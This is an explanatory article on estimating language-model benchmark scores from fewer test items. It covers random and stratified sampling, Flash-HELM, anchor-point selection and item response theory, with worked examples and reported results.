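# Evaluating language models with fewer test questions: subset selection, anchor points and adaptive testing

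## What a benchmark score costs and what a smaller test must recover

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, has about 14,000 items; SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, has 500. To get a model's score, a tester runs the model on every item and averages the results. Since about 2023, researchers have looked for ways to get nearly the same score, or nearly the same ranking of models, from a small fraction of the items. They call this efficient benchmarking or benchmark compression, and the items they run are the subset (in some papers, the "coreset" or "micro-benchmark").

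The set-up needs little notation. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, write $Y_{il}$ for the score of model $l$ on item $i$. It is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some benchmarks give partial credit. With $N$ items, the full score is the average

$$Z_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_{il}.$$

Where a benchmark has sections of unequal length that should count equally, a weighted average takes its place. Most methods also need a record of how earlier models did. That record is the response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Here is an invented one:

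| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Source model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Source model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Target model | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |

Source models have already been run on the whole benchmark. The target model is a new one whose full score a tester wants to estimate without running every item. In this table, all three source models get item 1 right, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Items 2 and 4 have identical columns, so the target's failure on item 2 is some reason to expect a failure on item 4. Most of the reduction in test questions in this field comes from patterns of that kind, which hold only if the target behaves like the source models.

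Real response matrices are hard to find because testers routinely discard item-level results once they have the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduced OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Its coverage is still uneven, with between 11 and 252 models per dataset.

### What a full run costs

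Papers most often quote the cost of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite of benchmarks that Stanford researchers released in 2022. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) reports that evaluating a single model on it took more than 4,000 GPU hours, or more than $10,000. Those figures are the top of the range. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), fees ran from $85 for one OpenAI coding model to $10,926 for AI21's J1-Jumbo, and open models took between 540 and 4,200 GPU hours.

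Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the tester pays for every token (a word or piece of a word). According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 produced over 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks, while the older GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million. The o1 run cost $2,767. In June 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) spent about $2,200, the most it had paid for any model, to run Claude Fable 5 on a single benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam.

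Agent benchmarks, in which a model takes dozens of steps per task with tools and a computer, cost a lot per item. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected prices for one pass with three frontier models. SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, and SWE-bench Multimodal, with 517 tasks, cost up to $2,270. Commit0, with only 54 tasks, cost up to $674, or over $12 a task. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that running one agent through a selection of those benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800.

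These costs multiply because developers test the same model repeatedly. They test checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. According to Hugging Face, the Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 candidates for evaluation. Perlitz and colleagues warned that testing checkpoints can cost more than training. Developers also compare prompts and training settings. A team that builds an agent re-runs the benchmark after each change to the prompt, the model or the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), and Shi and colleagues describe dozens of runs in one development cycle. Thirty runs of SWE-bench Verified at $760 each cost $22,800.

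Even a finished model now needs several runs. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and when Artificial Analysis tested them in September 2026, output ranged from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens and scores from 58 to 66. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in March 2026 that tests allowing only modest computation understate what models can do on cyber tasks, which is a reason to test with more than one limit. Artificial Analysis also repeats some benchmarks in its current index three or five times to average out chance.

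### The baseline: items drawn at random

The simplest way to save money is to draw $n$ of the $N$ items at random and report the average score on them. This requires no response matrix and no assumption about how models behave, so a more complex method is worth using only if it outperforms random sampling.

Its error is easy to work out. Suppose the model would answer a share $p$ of all items correctly. The score on one randomly drawn item is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and such a variable has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides the variance by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the subset's average and the full score:

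$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A tester would not run the same item twice, so the draws are not quite independent. Each correct item that leaves the pool makes the next correct one slightly less likely, which gives any two draws a covariance of $-p(1-p)/(N-1)$. Adding up the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances, and dividing by $n^2$, yields

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

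The extra factor is the finite-population correction. It shrinks to zero when $n = N$, as it must, since a tester who runs every item knows the full score exactly. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Items drawn | Without correction | Benchmark of 14,000 items | Benchmark of 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.58 | 4.57 | 4.47 |
| 400 | 2.29 | 2.26 | 2.05 |
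| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.02 |

If a model scores 70% on a benchmark the size of MMLU, a random sample of 100 questions will give an estimate between 61% and 79% about 95% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The size of the full benchmark hardly matters until the sample becomes a sizeable part of it.

Papers usually report the average size of the error instead of the standard error. For bell-shaped errors, the average is about 0.8 times the standard error, so a random draw of 100 MMLU items misses this model's score by about 3.6 points on average. If a method is reported to miss by 2 points on average with 100 items, random drawing would need roughly 330 items to match it. The fair measure of the method's benefit is this threefold reduction, rather than the 140-fold reduction from the full 14,000 items.

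Comparing two models is harder than scoring one. If two models have true scores of 72% and 68%, and each is tested on its own 100 random items, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points. Giving both models the same items helps, because an unluckily hard draw then lowers both scores. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the items, the standard error falls to 4.5 points, which is still larger than the 4-point gap between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of item-by-item comparison and urges developers to publish standard errors with their scores.

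Miller's standard errors measure a broader uncertainty than the corrected formula above. He treats even the full score as an estimate of how the model would do on the wider population of questions from which the benchmark was drawn, so some uncertainty remains after a complete run. This uncertainty is larger when results are clustered, for instance when a tester samples several answers to the same item. Standard errors that account for clustering can be more than three times the naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons. A subset method can at best recover the full score, including its noise.

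### Stratified sampling and Flash-HELM

A small random draw may contain too many law questions and hardly any chemistry. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the benchmark into groups, such as school subjects, and drawing a set number of items at random from each. In the version that Polo and colleagues describe, the numbers of items drawn from any two groups differ by at most one, which suits benchmarks whose full score counts all groups equally.

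Setting a quota for each group helps more when the model's accuracy differs more between groups. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on the easy half of a benchmark and 50% on the hard half. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points with one hundred items drawn at random from the whole benchmark, and 4.1 with fifty drawn from each half. The quota removes the variation in how many hard items are drawn, but the score still depends on which ones are drawn. If the two halves were equally difficult, the quota would not reduce the standard error.

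Perlitz and colleagues at IBM Research made the first systematic study of how far testers could cut a large suite before its results changed. They used HELM's published results for 37 models on about 65,000 items. The items come from 40 datasets, which HELM groups into 16 "scenarios" such as question answering and summarisation. HELM ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats in each scenario, averaged over the scenarios.

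The team asked how the results would look if HELM's designers had made different but equally sensible choices. They drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16, with repeats allowed, so some scenarios appeared more than once and others not at all. They then recomputed the ranking and compared it with the original, repeating the whole process 1,000 times. They did the same for datasets and for examples. Their summary measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the agreement between the recomputed and original rankings.

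Model rankings on HELM depended much more on the choice of scenarios than on the individual examples within them. Different scenarios could easily have changed the ranking and the winner, so dropping whole datasets, a common shortcut, is a poor way to shorten the benchmark. Using a tenth of the examples in each scenario left the ranking nearly unchanged, and even using 1/400 of them kept models in the same small groups. This makes sense because HELM has tens of thousands of examples but only 16 scenarios.

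Models with adjacent ranks often swapped places even when every example was used. For models two ranks apart, a quarter of the computation brought the chance of a swap below 5% on average, and for models further apart a hundredth or less was enough. The win rate itself caused some of this instability. The top two models on HELM, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the weaker Cohere Medium was in the comparison, because a model that beats an added model in every scenario, even narrowly, gains a win in each one.

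Perlitz and colleagues turned these findings into a staged procedure called Flash-HELM, based on the idea that a tester needs an exact rank for a strong model but only a rough one for a weak model. They split the ranking into tiers (rank 1, ranks 2–4, 5–9, 10–19, and 20 or below) and required more precision towards the top. A new model is first tested on 20 examples. If it ranks so low that the likely error of such a small sample could not lift it out of the bottom tier, testing stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, then 200, then 1,000, then the maximum, with the same check at each stage. For example, suppose a model ranks 30th on the first sample, and a sample of that size can misplace a model by four ranks. Testing stops because the model would still be in the bottom tier even if it belonged in 26th place.

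Flash-HELM ranked seven models left out of the analysis. Its ranks were close to those from the full suite, within the precision the team had set for each tier, and it used up to 200 times less computation. Seven models on one benchmark is a small test. The largest savings also go to the models of least interest, since a contender for first place gets the full run.

### Two yardsticks that can disagree

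Flash-HELM returns a rank. Other methods return a score, and researchers judge the two kinds of result by different measures. For scores the usual one is mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true full score over $m$ test models:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} |\hat{Z}_l - Z_l|.$$

For rankings it is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models. If $C$ pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite order, then, with no ties,

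$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and near 0 for unrelated ones. A method can do well on one measure and terribly on the other, as these made-up results for four models show:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | MAE | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 72 | 71 | 70 | 69 | | |
| Method X | 62 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 10 | 1 |
| Method Y | 69 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 2 | −1 |

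Method X would suit a developer who only wants to pick the best of the four models, but it would badly mislead anyone who needs to know whether a model scores above 65%. Method Y's error is low enough to look excellent in a paper, but it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order.

Both measures also depend on which models are tested. A method that estimates 70.5 for every model here, without running any items, has a mean absolute error of 1 point. If the four models had scored 90, 70, 50 and 30, giving them all the same estimate would produce a large error, while almost any reasonable subset would rank them correctly. Either measure therefore means little without the spread of the models' scores and the result of random sampling on the same models.

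### Three choices that separate the methods

In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers on the subject. Of these, 101 propose a way to reduce the resources an evaluation needs, and the other 18 analyse benchmarks or existing methods. The survey describes all the proposed methods with the same steps. The evaluator runs a part of the evaluation that needs fewer resources, combines the results with whatever else is known, and estimates what the full evaluation would have given, to within some tolerance. The designer of such a method has three main decisions to make.

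Selection methods differ in the information they use. Some look only at the items, for example at their text or subject. This takes little computation, but two questions that look different may test the same ability. Others use the response matrix, which can support smaller subsets but depends on the target resembling the source models. Ling and colleagues note that when new models are much stronger than old ones, this advantage may shrink until random sampling is competitive again. A third group uses information from the target itself that takes little computation to obtain, such as its results on a short trial run. Among methods that choose a fixed subset of a single benchmark, the survey counts 10 papers that use only the items, 26 that use the response matrix and 15 that use information from the target. Another 14 papers choose a fixed selection across several benchmarks at once.

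Test items can be chosen before testing starts or as it proceeds. A subset fixed in advance lets the tester run all items in parallel and gives every model the same test. An adaptive method uses the answers so far to pick the next item (21 papers) or to decide when to stop (15 papers, including Flash-HELM). Adaptive testing can choose the items that are most informative about the model being tested. However, it takes longer because each round has to wait for the previous one, and it may score two models on different items.

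The last decision is how to estimate the full score from the subset. A plain average works for a random sample but not for items picked because they were hard or informative, since those aren't typical of the benchmark. Anchor-point methods choose items to represent groups of items on which models succeed and fail together, then weight each answer by the size of its group. Methods based on item response theory, a statistical model of test-takers' ability and items' difficulty, estimate the target's ability and predict its answers to the remaining items. Others fit a regression from subset results to full scores. All three approaches assume that patterns among the source models also hold for the target. If the tester draws items with known but unequal probabilities, importance weighting can correct the average without that assumption. It divides each result by the item's relative chance of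 selection, though very uneven weights make the estimate noisier.

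## Anchor points: letting one item stand for many

Items with identical columns in a response matrix, like items 2 and 4 in the earlier example, are redundant, but real columns seldom match exactly. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) bases its selection method on a looser form of this redundancy. It uses each model's confidence, meaning the probability the model gave to the correct answer, rather than only whether the model was right or wrong. Across models, confidence on one item often rises and falls with confidence on another. When this correlation is strong, a tester can run one item and infer the result on the other. An item that stands for a whole group in this way is an anchor point.

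### Items that rise and fall together

The evidence came from six tasks in GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests older than MMLU. One task is to decide whether a film review is positive, and another is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The team collected confidences from 27 models of the BERT family, which developers train separately for each task, and from 60 pairings of a GPT-style model with a prompt, for a total of 87.

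They then measured how simple each table of confidences was. A table has rank 2 if every column is a weighted sum of the same two columns, whereas a table with 87 unrelated rows would have rank 87. Tables of rank 2 to 7, depending on the task, reproduced the real confidences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of that size can still flip a borderline answer, but it is small given how much simpler these tables are.

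In *SparseEval*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found groups of similar items on six other benchmarks, including MMLU and the maths test GSM8K, using right-or-wrong results from about 5,000 models. The groups were weaker on MMLU. Some of the similarity is trivial, because their measure treats two easy items as alike when nearly every model passes both. Vivek and colleagues used correlation, which subtracts each item's average first and so measures only how the items vary together.

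Questions that the same models tend to get right need not look alike. In a small test of 14 models on six MMLU subjects, high-school physics and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other two subjects, but models that did well on one often did not do well on the other. Models' results on a college chemistry question were as closely related to their results on clinical knowledge questions as to their results on other chemistry questions.

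### From correlations to a weighted score

Write $c_{il}$ for the confidence of model $l$ on item $i$. Confidence cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight-line relation between two items can hold over only part of the range. Vivek and colleagues therefore stretch the scale with the logit transform,

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.99 into 4.6. For every pair of items they compute the correlation $r_{ij}$ of these values across the source models, and take $1 - r_{ij}$ as the distance between the items. The distance is 0 for items that move in perfect step, 1 for unrelated items and 2 for exact opposites.

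A clustering method called K-medoids then picks $n$ anchors $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Each item joins the anchor with which it correlates most strongly, which divides the benchmark into groups $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$, each containing its own anchor. The best anchors make the total distance from items to their anchors as small as possible:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_n}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j \in Q_k}\left(1 - r_{a_k j}\right).$$

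Checking every possible set of anchors would take too long, so the algorithm starts from one set and tries swapping an anchor for another item. It keeps any swap that lowers the total and stops when none does. K-medoids suits the purpose because the centre of each group is always a real item, whereas the more common k-means method uses an average that may not match any actual question. Later implementations such as the one in *Scales++* (2025) use k-means and take the item nearest to each centre. Some implementations cluster items by their estimated difficulty and discrimination in item response theory instead of by the models' raw results.

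The target model then answers only the anchors. Its Anchor Point Weighted score is the average of its confidences on them, weighted by group size:

$$\text{APW}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |Q_k|\, c_{a_k l}.$$

A second variant, the Anchor Point Predictor, estimates the target's confidence on every item it has not run. For each such item $j$ with anchor $a$, it fits a straight line through the source models' results,

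$$\text{logit}(c_{jl}) \approx m_j\,\text{logit}(c_{al}) + b_j,$$

then puts in the target's confidence on the anchor and reverses the logit. The predictor yields a guess for each item, from which a tester can compute accuracy or look for weak spots. It also assumes more. The weighted score needs items to move together in the target roughly as they did in the source models, while the predictor needs the target to lie close to the fitted lines.

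### A worked example

Suppose five source models, A to E, have each answered eight items with two possible answers per item. The table shows each model's confidence in the correct answer to each item. A tester can run the target model on only two of the items.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean of all eight | Weighted score from items 3 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
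| A | .95 | .90 | .80 | .90 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .40 | .72 | .65 |
| B | .90 | .80 | .70 | .90 | .80 | .20 | .30 | .10 | .59 | .48 |
| C | .80 | .70 | .50 | .60 | .40 | .70 | .80 | .60 | .64 | .54 |
| D | .60 | .50 | .30 | .40 | .30 | .90 | .90 | .80 | .59 | .49 |
| E | .50 | .30 | .20 | .40 | .10 | .30 | .40 | .20 | .30 | .20 |
| Target | ? | ? | .70 | ? | ? | ? | ? | .20 | ? | .51 |

After the logit transform, the values for item 3 are 1.39, 0.85, 0, −0.85, −1.39, and those for item 8 are −0.41, −2.20, 0.41, 1.39, −1.39. Their correlation is −0.26. Items 1 to 5 all correlate with one another above 0.9, as do items 6 to 8, and every correlation between the two groups is negative, so K-medoids separates the items into those groups. Item 3 has the smallest total distance to the other members of the first group (0.12, against 0.31 for item 5), so it becomes that group's anchor. By the same criterion,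 item 8 becomes the anchor for the second group.

The target has a confidence of 0.70 on item 3 and 0.20 on item 8. Item 3 stands for five items and item 8 for three, so the weighted score is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.70 + 3 \times 0.20}{8} \approx 0.51,$$

which puts the target third, behind A and C.

The weighted scores in the last column rank the source models almost exactly as the full means do, but every one is about 0.1 too low because both anchors happen to be harder than the average item in their groups. Correlation doesn't reflect this difference in difficulty, since two items can be perfectly correlated even when one is always harder than the other. Vivek and colleagues therefore offer the weighted score only as a way to rank models.

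The predictor corrects the level. Its line for item 1 has a slope of 1.06 and an intercept of 1.39, so the target's logit of 0.85 on item 3 gives a predicted logit of 2.29 on item 1, which is a confidence of 0.91. The same calculation gives confidences of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.68 for items 2, 4 and 5, and 0.33 and 0.41 for items 6 and 7. The estimated mean confidence is 0.61, which again places the target third. If a confidence above 0.5 counts as a correct answer, the predictor estimates that the target gets items 1 to 5 right and the rest wrong, for an accuracy of 62.5%.

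### How well anchors rank models

In the main test, Vivek and colleagues drew 10 of the 87 test-takers at random as source models, chose anchors from their results, and ranked the other 77. They repeated this with 100 random draws for every subset size from 1 to 30 items. They measured ranking accuracy as the area under the curve of Kendall's tau against subset size, divided by the largest possible area, which amounts to the average tau over those sizes.

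| GLUE task | Random items | Anchor points, weighted | Anchor points, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 0.685 | 0.757 | 0.727 |
| QQP (are the questions duplicates?) | 0.669 | 0.756 | 0.701 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.366 | 0.483 | 0.462 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 0.321 | 0.439 | 0.303 |
| MRPC (do the sentences mean the same?) | 0.687 | 0.726 | 0.716 |
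| MNLI (does it follow, conflict or neither?) | 0.438 | 0.544 | 0.517 |
| Average | 0.528 | 0.612 | 0.571 |

A tau of 0.612 means that about 81% of model pairs are ranked in the right order, compared with about 76% for 0.528, so the gain is modest. Using confidence in place of right and wrong answers does not explain it, since the average confidence on random items scored only 0.522. Clustering items by the similarity of their text scored 0.327 with a general-purpose text encoder and 0.523, about the same as random items, with an encoder trained on the task itself.

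The advantage is largest for the smallest subsets. On the film reviews, three anchors identified the better of two models 84% of the time, against 67% for three random items. The anchors were an easy review with a weight of 0.47, one of medium difficulty with a weight of 0.48, and a hard one with a weight of 0.05.

Developers will often have free open models as sources and expensive closed ones as targets. With 10 open models as sources and OpenAI's models as targets, the weighted score averaged 0.573, against 0.502 for random items. On the six MMLU subjects, with seven source models and seven targets, it averaged 0.445, against 0.378 for random items. The method did worse than random on one of these subjects, Global Facts, whose questions ask for isolated statistics. Whether a model knows one such statistic is weak evidence of whether it knows another, and seven models are too few to tell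 a real correlation from a chance one.

The predictor also predicted individual answers fairly well. With 10 anchors and 10 source models, its predictions matched the target's actual answers on 80% of items on average. A much simpler method matched 79%. It runs the target on 10 random items, finds the source model with the most similar confidences, and uses that model's answers as the predictions for all other items. With 50 source models, this method did slightly better than the anchor method, 84% to 82%.

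Vivek and colleagues also draw the distances between items as a two-dimensional map, on which items that are hard for the same models lie close together. Colouring this anchor point map by a model's predicted confidences shows where the model is weak, which a single average score would hide. On the duplicate-question task, Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base did better overall than OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but it failed in one region where the OpenAI model was mostly right.

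### Where anchor points stop helping

The weighted score's ranking accuracy levels off as the subset nears 100 items. In 19 of the 30 combinations of task and model family tested, random sampling caught up before 100 items, and in 5 of those it went on to do better. Part of the reason is that the weighted score averages confidence in the correct answer, while the benchmark counts correct answers. Suppose one model gets every item right with a confidence of 0.6, and another gets 80% right with a confidence of 0.95 and gives the correct answer a confidence of 0.05 on the rest. The first model has higher accuracy (100% to 80%) but lower average confidence (0.60 to 0.77), so the weighted score would rank them in the wrong order even if it used every item. Random sampling doesn't have this limit because it scores each answer as right or wrong.

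Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, found a second cause on newer benchmarks. They measured the smallest accuracy gap at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that gap was 4.1 percentage points with 50 anchor points and 6.6 with 50 random items. With 100 items, the gaps were 3.7 and 4.4. With 1,000 items, anchor points were the worst of the six methods they compared.

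They suspect that uneven groups are the cause. With 1,000 anchors, 47% of the groups held a single item, while the largest tenth of the groups held half the benchmark. If the errors on different anchors are independent and equally large, an average with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1 is as noisy as a plain average of $1/\sum w_k^2$ items. Here 100 anchors share half the weight and 900 share the other half, so the estimate from all 1,000 is at most as precise as a plain average of 360 items.

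Zhang and colleagues report more erratic results. On MMLU, the average error in the estimated score fell from 4.9 points with 20 anchors to 2.0 with 80, about half what a random draw of 80 items would give for a model with 70% accuracy. With 100 anchors, it jumped to 7.9. The error also jumped on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 2.3 to 10.6, and to a lesser degree on GSM8K, but not on the other three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the jumps to weights that depend only on cluster size, but such a sudden change looks more like a poor choice of anchors in one run than a steady effect of subset size.

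Other evidence also suggests that the choice of anchor points is unstable. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found that anchor points selected using different groups of source models on ARC gave two visibly different sets of predictions. Much of the error came from the weighted average, and fitting a kernel ridge regression (a flexible kind of regression) to the same anchors reduced it. This fits the worked example, in which the estimated scores ranked the models correctly but were at the wrong level. Yauney and colleagues also found on MMLU-Pro that 100 anchor points estimated individual models' scores less accurately than 100 random items did, but ranked pairs of models better.

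Results from old models may also not help enough to justify the effort of collecting them. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) reports a test in which anchors were chosen using results from 33 models and then used to evaluate 33 others. When the subset was a fairly large part of the benchmark, anchor points did no better than methods that use no model results. They did slightly better only when the subset was a small fraction of the benchmark, and that advantage varied a lot depending on how the models were split.

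The most serious limit is that a target may not follow the source models' pattern. With 60 source models and 30 anchors, the predictor matched 92% of the answers of Falcon-7B, an open model, on the film reviews. On the duplicate questions, also with 60 source models, it matched only 54% of the answers of OpenAI's text-curie-001, barely better than chance. That model's successes and failures were scattered across the whole map. Patterns learned from BERT models alone also transferred poorly to other families, so Vivek and colleagues advise drawing source models from several families, but they have no theory of which ones to pick. For some protection, a tester can also run a few dozen random items and compare the answers with the predictions, though this reduces the saving.

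A small group of film reviews in a sparse part of the map stayed badly represented, whatever the random seed or number of anchors. This is likely because the objective adds up distances over all items, so a group of ten unusual items among 872 contributes little to the total, and a new anchor usually lowers the total more elsewhere. Vivek and colleagues warn that small subsets could hide poor performance in uncommon uses, such as languages with little training data, and the same weakness matters for anyone looking for rare failures.

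### Representative and discriminating subsets

Anchor points aim to be representative, which means that the subset should contain easy, middling and hard items in proportion to the benchmark, or make up for any imbalance with weights. A different aim is to pick the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) tries both. Its discriminating version computes the variance of each item's scores across $K$ source models,

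$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(s_{ik} - \bar{s}_i\right)^2,$$

where $s_{ik}$ is model $k$'s score on item $i$ and $\bar{s}_i$ is the item's average, and keeps the items with the highest values.

A subset chosen to discriminate between models leaves out very easy and very hard items, which provide little information. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* that, other things being equal, the information in an answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the model gets the item right. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01, so an item the model is equally likely to get right or wrong is about 25 times as informative as a very easy or very hard one. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) had already made this point about items that every system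 passes or every system fails.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, every model passes the same 600 and fails the same 100. On the remaining 300, model X gets 50% right and model Y gets 70%, so their full scores are 75% and 81%. A discriminating subset of 30 items, all from those 300, would give scores of about 50% and 70%. Both are far too low, but the gap has grown from 6 points to 20. If the two models' errors are independent, the 20-point gap is 1.6 times its standard error, while the 6-point gap on 30 random items from the whole benchmark is only 0.6 times its standard error. The discriminating subset is therefore much better for deciding which model is stronger, but it is useless for reporting a score unless the tester knows how to convert one scale to the other.

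With a perfect grouping, three anchors weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would restore the scale, but a single medium-difficulty item would have to represent 300. Vivek and colleagues argue that representative subsets also discriminate well between models, and their ranking results support this for small subsets. However, the weight these subsets give to easy items does not help separate the models.

The items that a discriminating subset leaves out also depend on the source models. An item that every source model fails has no variance and is dropped, even though it may be the first to separate a stronger model from the rest. Bowyer and colleagues compared the two approaches on MMLU and found that anchor points covered the full range of difficulty, while their own selection method concentrated on items of medium difficulty. Their method predicted scores better for models similar to the source models.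 They advise against using its subsets on much better or worse models, which may pass or fail every item.

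## Modelling ability and difficulty to estimate the full score

Exam boards often have to compare candidates who sat different exams. Raw marks are a poor guide, since 70% on a hard exam can take more skill than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use right and wrong answers to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty on a common scale. Test-makers use it for the SAT, the GRE and the TOEFL, and Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI developers should adopt it too.

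When item response theory (IRT) is applied to a benchmark, the models are the test takers and the response matrix records their results. Anchor points rely on direct similarities between items, whereas IRT describes each item with a few numbers. A tester can use those numbers to estimate the target model's ability from a small number of answers, then predict its results on the remaining items.

### The logistic curve

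The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the gap between its ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

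The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$, which multiplies the gap:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

For an item of difficulty 0, the chances of a correct answer are:

| Discrimination | Ability −2 | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

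Raising the difficulty shifts the whole curve towards higher ability without changing its shape. Raising the discrimination makes the curve steeper around its midpoint, where its slope is $a/4$. If an item's discrimination is very high, nearly every model above a certain ability passes it and nearly every model below that ability fails it. If the discrimination is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well.

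Discrimination can also be negative, meaning that weaker models are more likely to answer correctly than stronger ones. This is often a sign that the item is faulty. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the item with the most negative discrimination in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, was a question about why demand for rentals had decreased, but the answer in the key was that demand for better housing had increased.

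Some versions add a third parameter for guessing, because a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. A fourth parameter can cap the chance of a correct answer below 100% for questions with a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

Neither the abilities nor the item parameters are known at the start. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes one way to estimate both, which begins with a rough guess at each model's ability, such as its number of correct answers. The software then finds the item parameters that best fit those abilities, re-estimates the abilities from those parameters, and repeats until the fit is good enough. The resulting abilities are relative to the models used for fitting. An ability of 1.2 usually means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of those models, so fitting on a different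 set can give different values.

Once the item parameters are fixed, estimating a new model's ability is easy. Suppose a benchmark has five items with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1. The new model runs only the middle three and gets the first two right and the third wrong. The chance of exactly those answers would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or 27%, if its ability were 0, and 23% if its ability were 2. The chance peaks at 33% for an ability of 0.8, which is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate.

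When discriminations differ, two models with the same number of correct answers can get different abilities. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which

$$\sum_i a_i\,y_i = \sum_i a_i\,p_i(\theta),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer to an item with a discrimination of 2 therefore counts twice as much as one to an item with a discrimination of 1.

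### How much one answer narrows the estimate

Fisher information measures how much an item's answer narrows the estimate of ability. In the two-parameter model it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,p(1-p).$$

The last section discussed the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. The factor $a^2$ means that doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its information at that point. Further away, the steeper item loses its advantage:

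| Gap between ability and difficulty | Information, discrimination 1 | Information, discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A highly discriminating item measures ability precisely over a narrow range, while a less discriminating item covers a wider range with less precision. A subset meant for models of widely varying ability therefore needs highly discriminating items at many levels of difficulty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty in item response models, reports that the information computed from fitted parameters falls to almost zero for many items, especially for the weakest and strongest language models.

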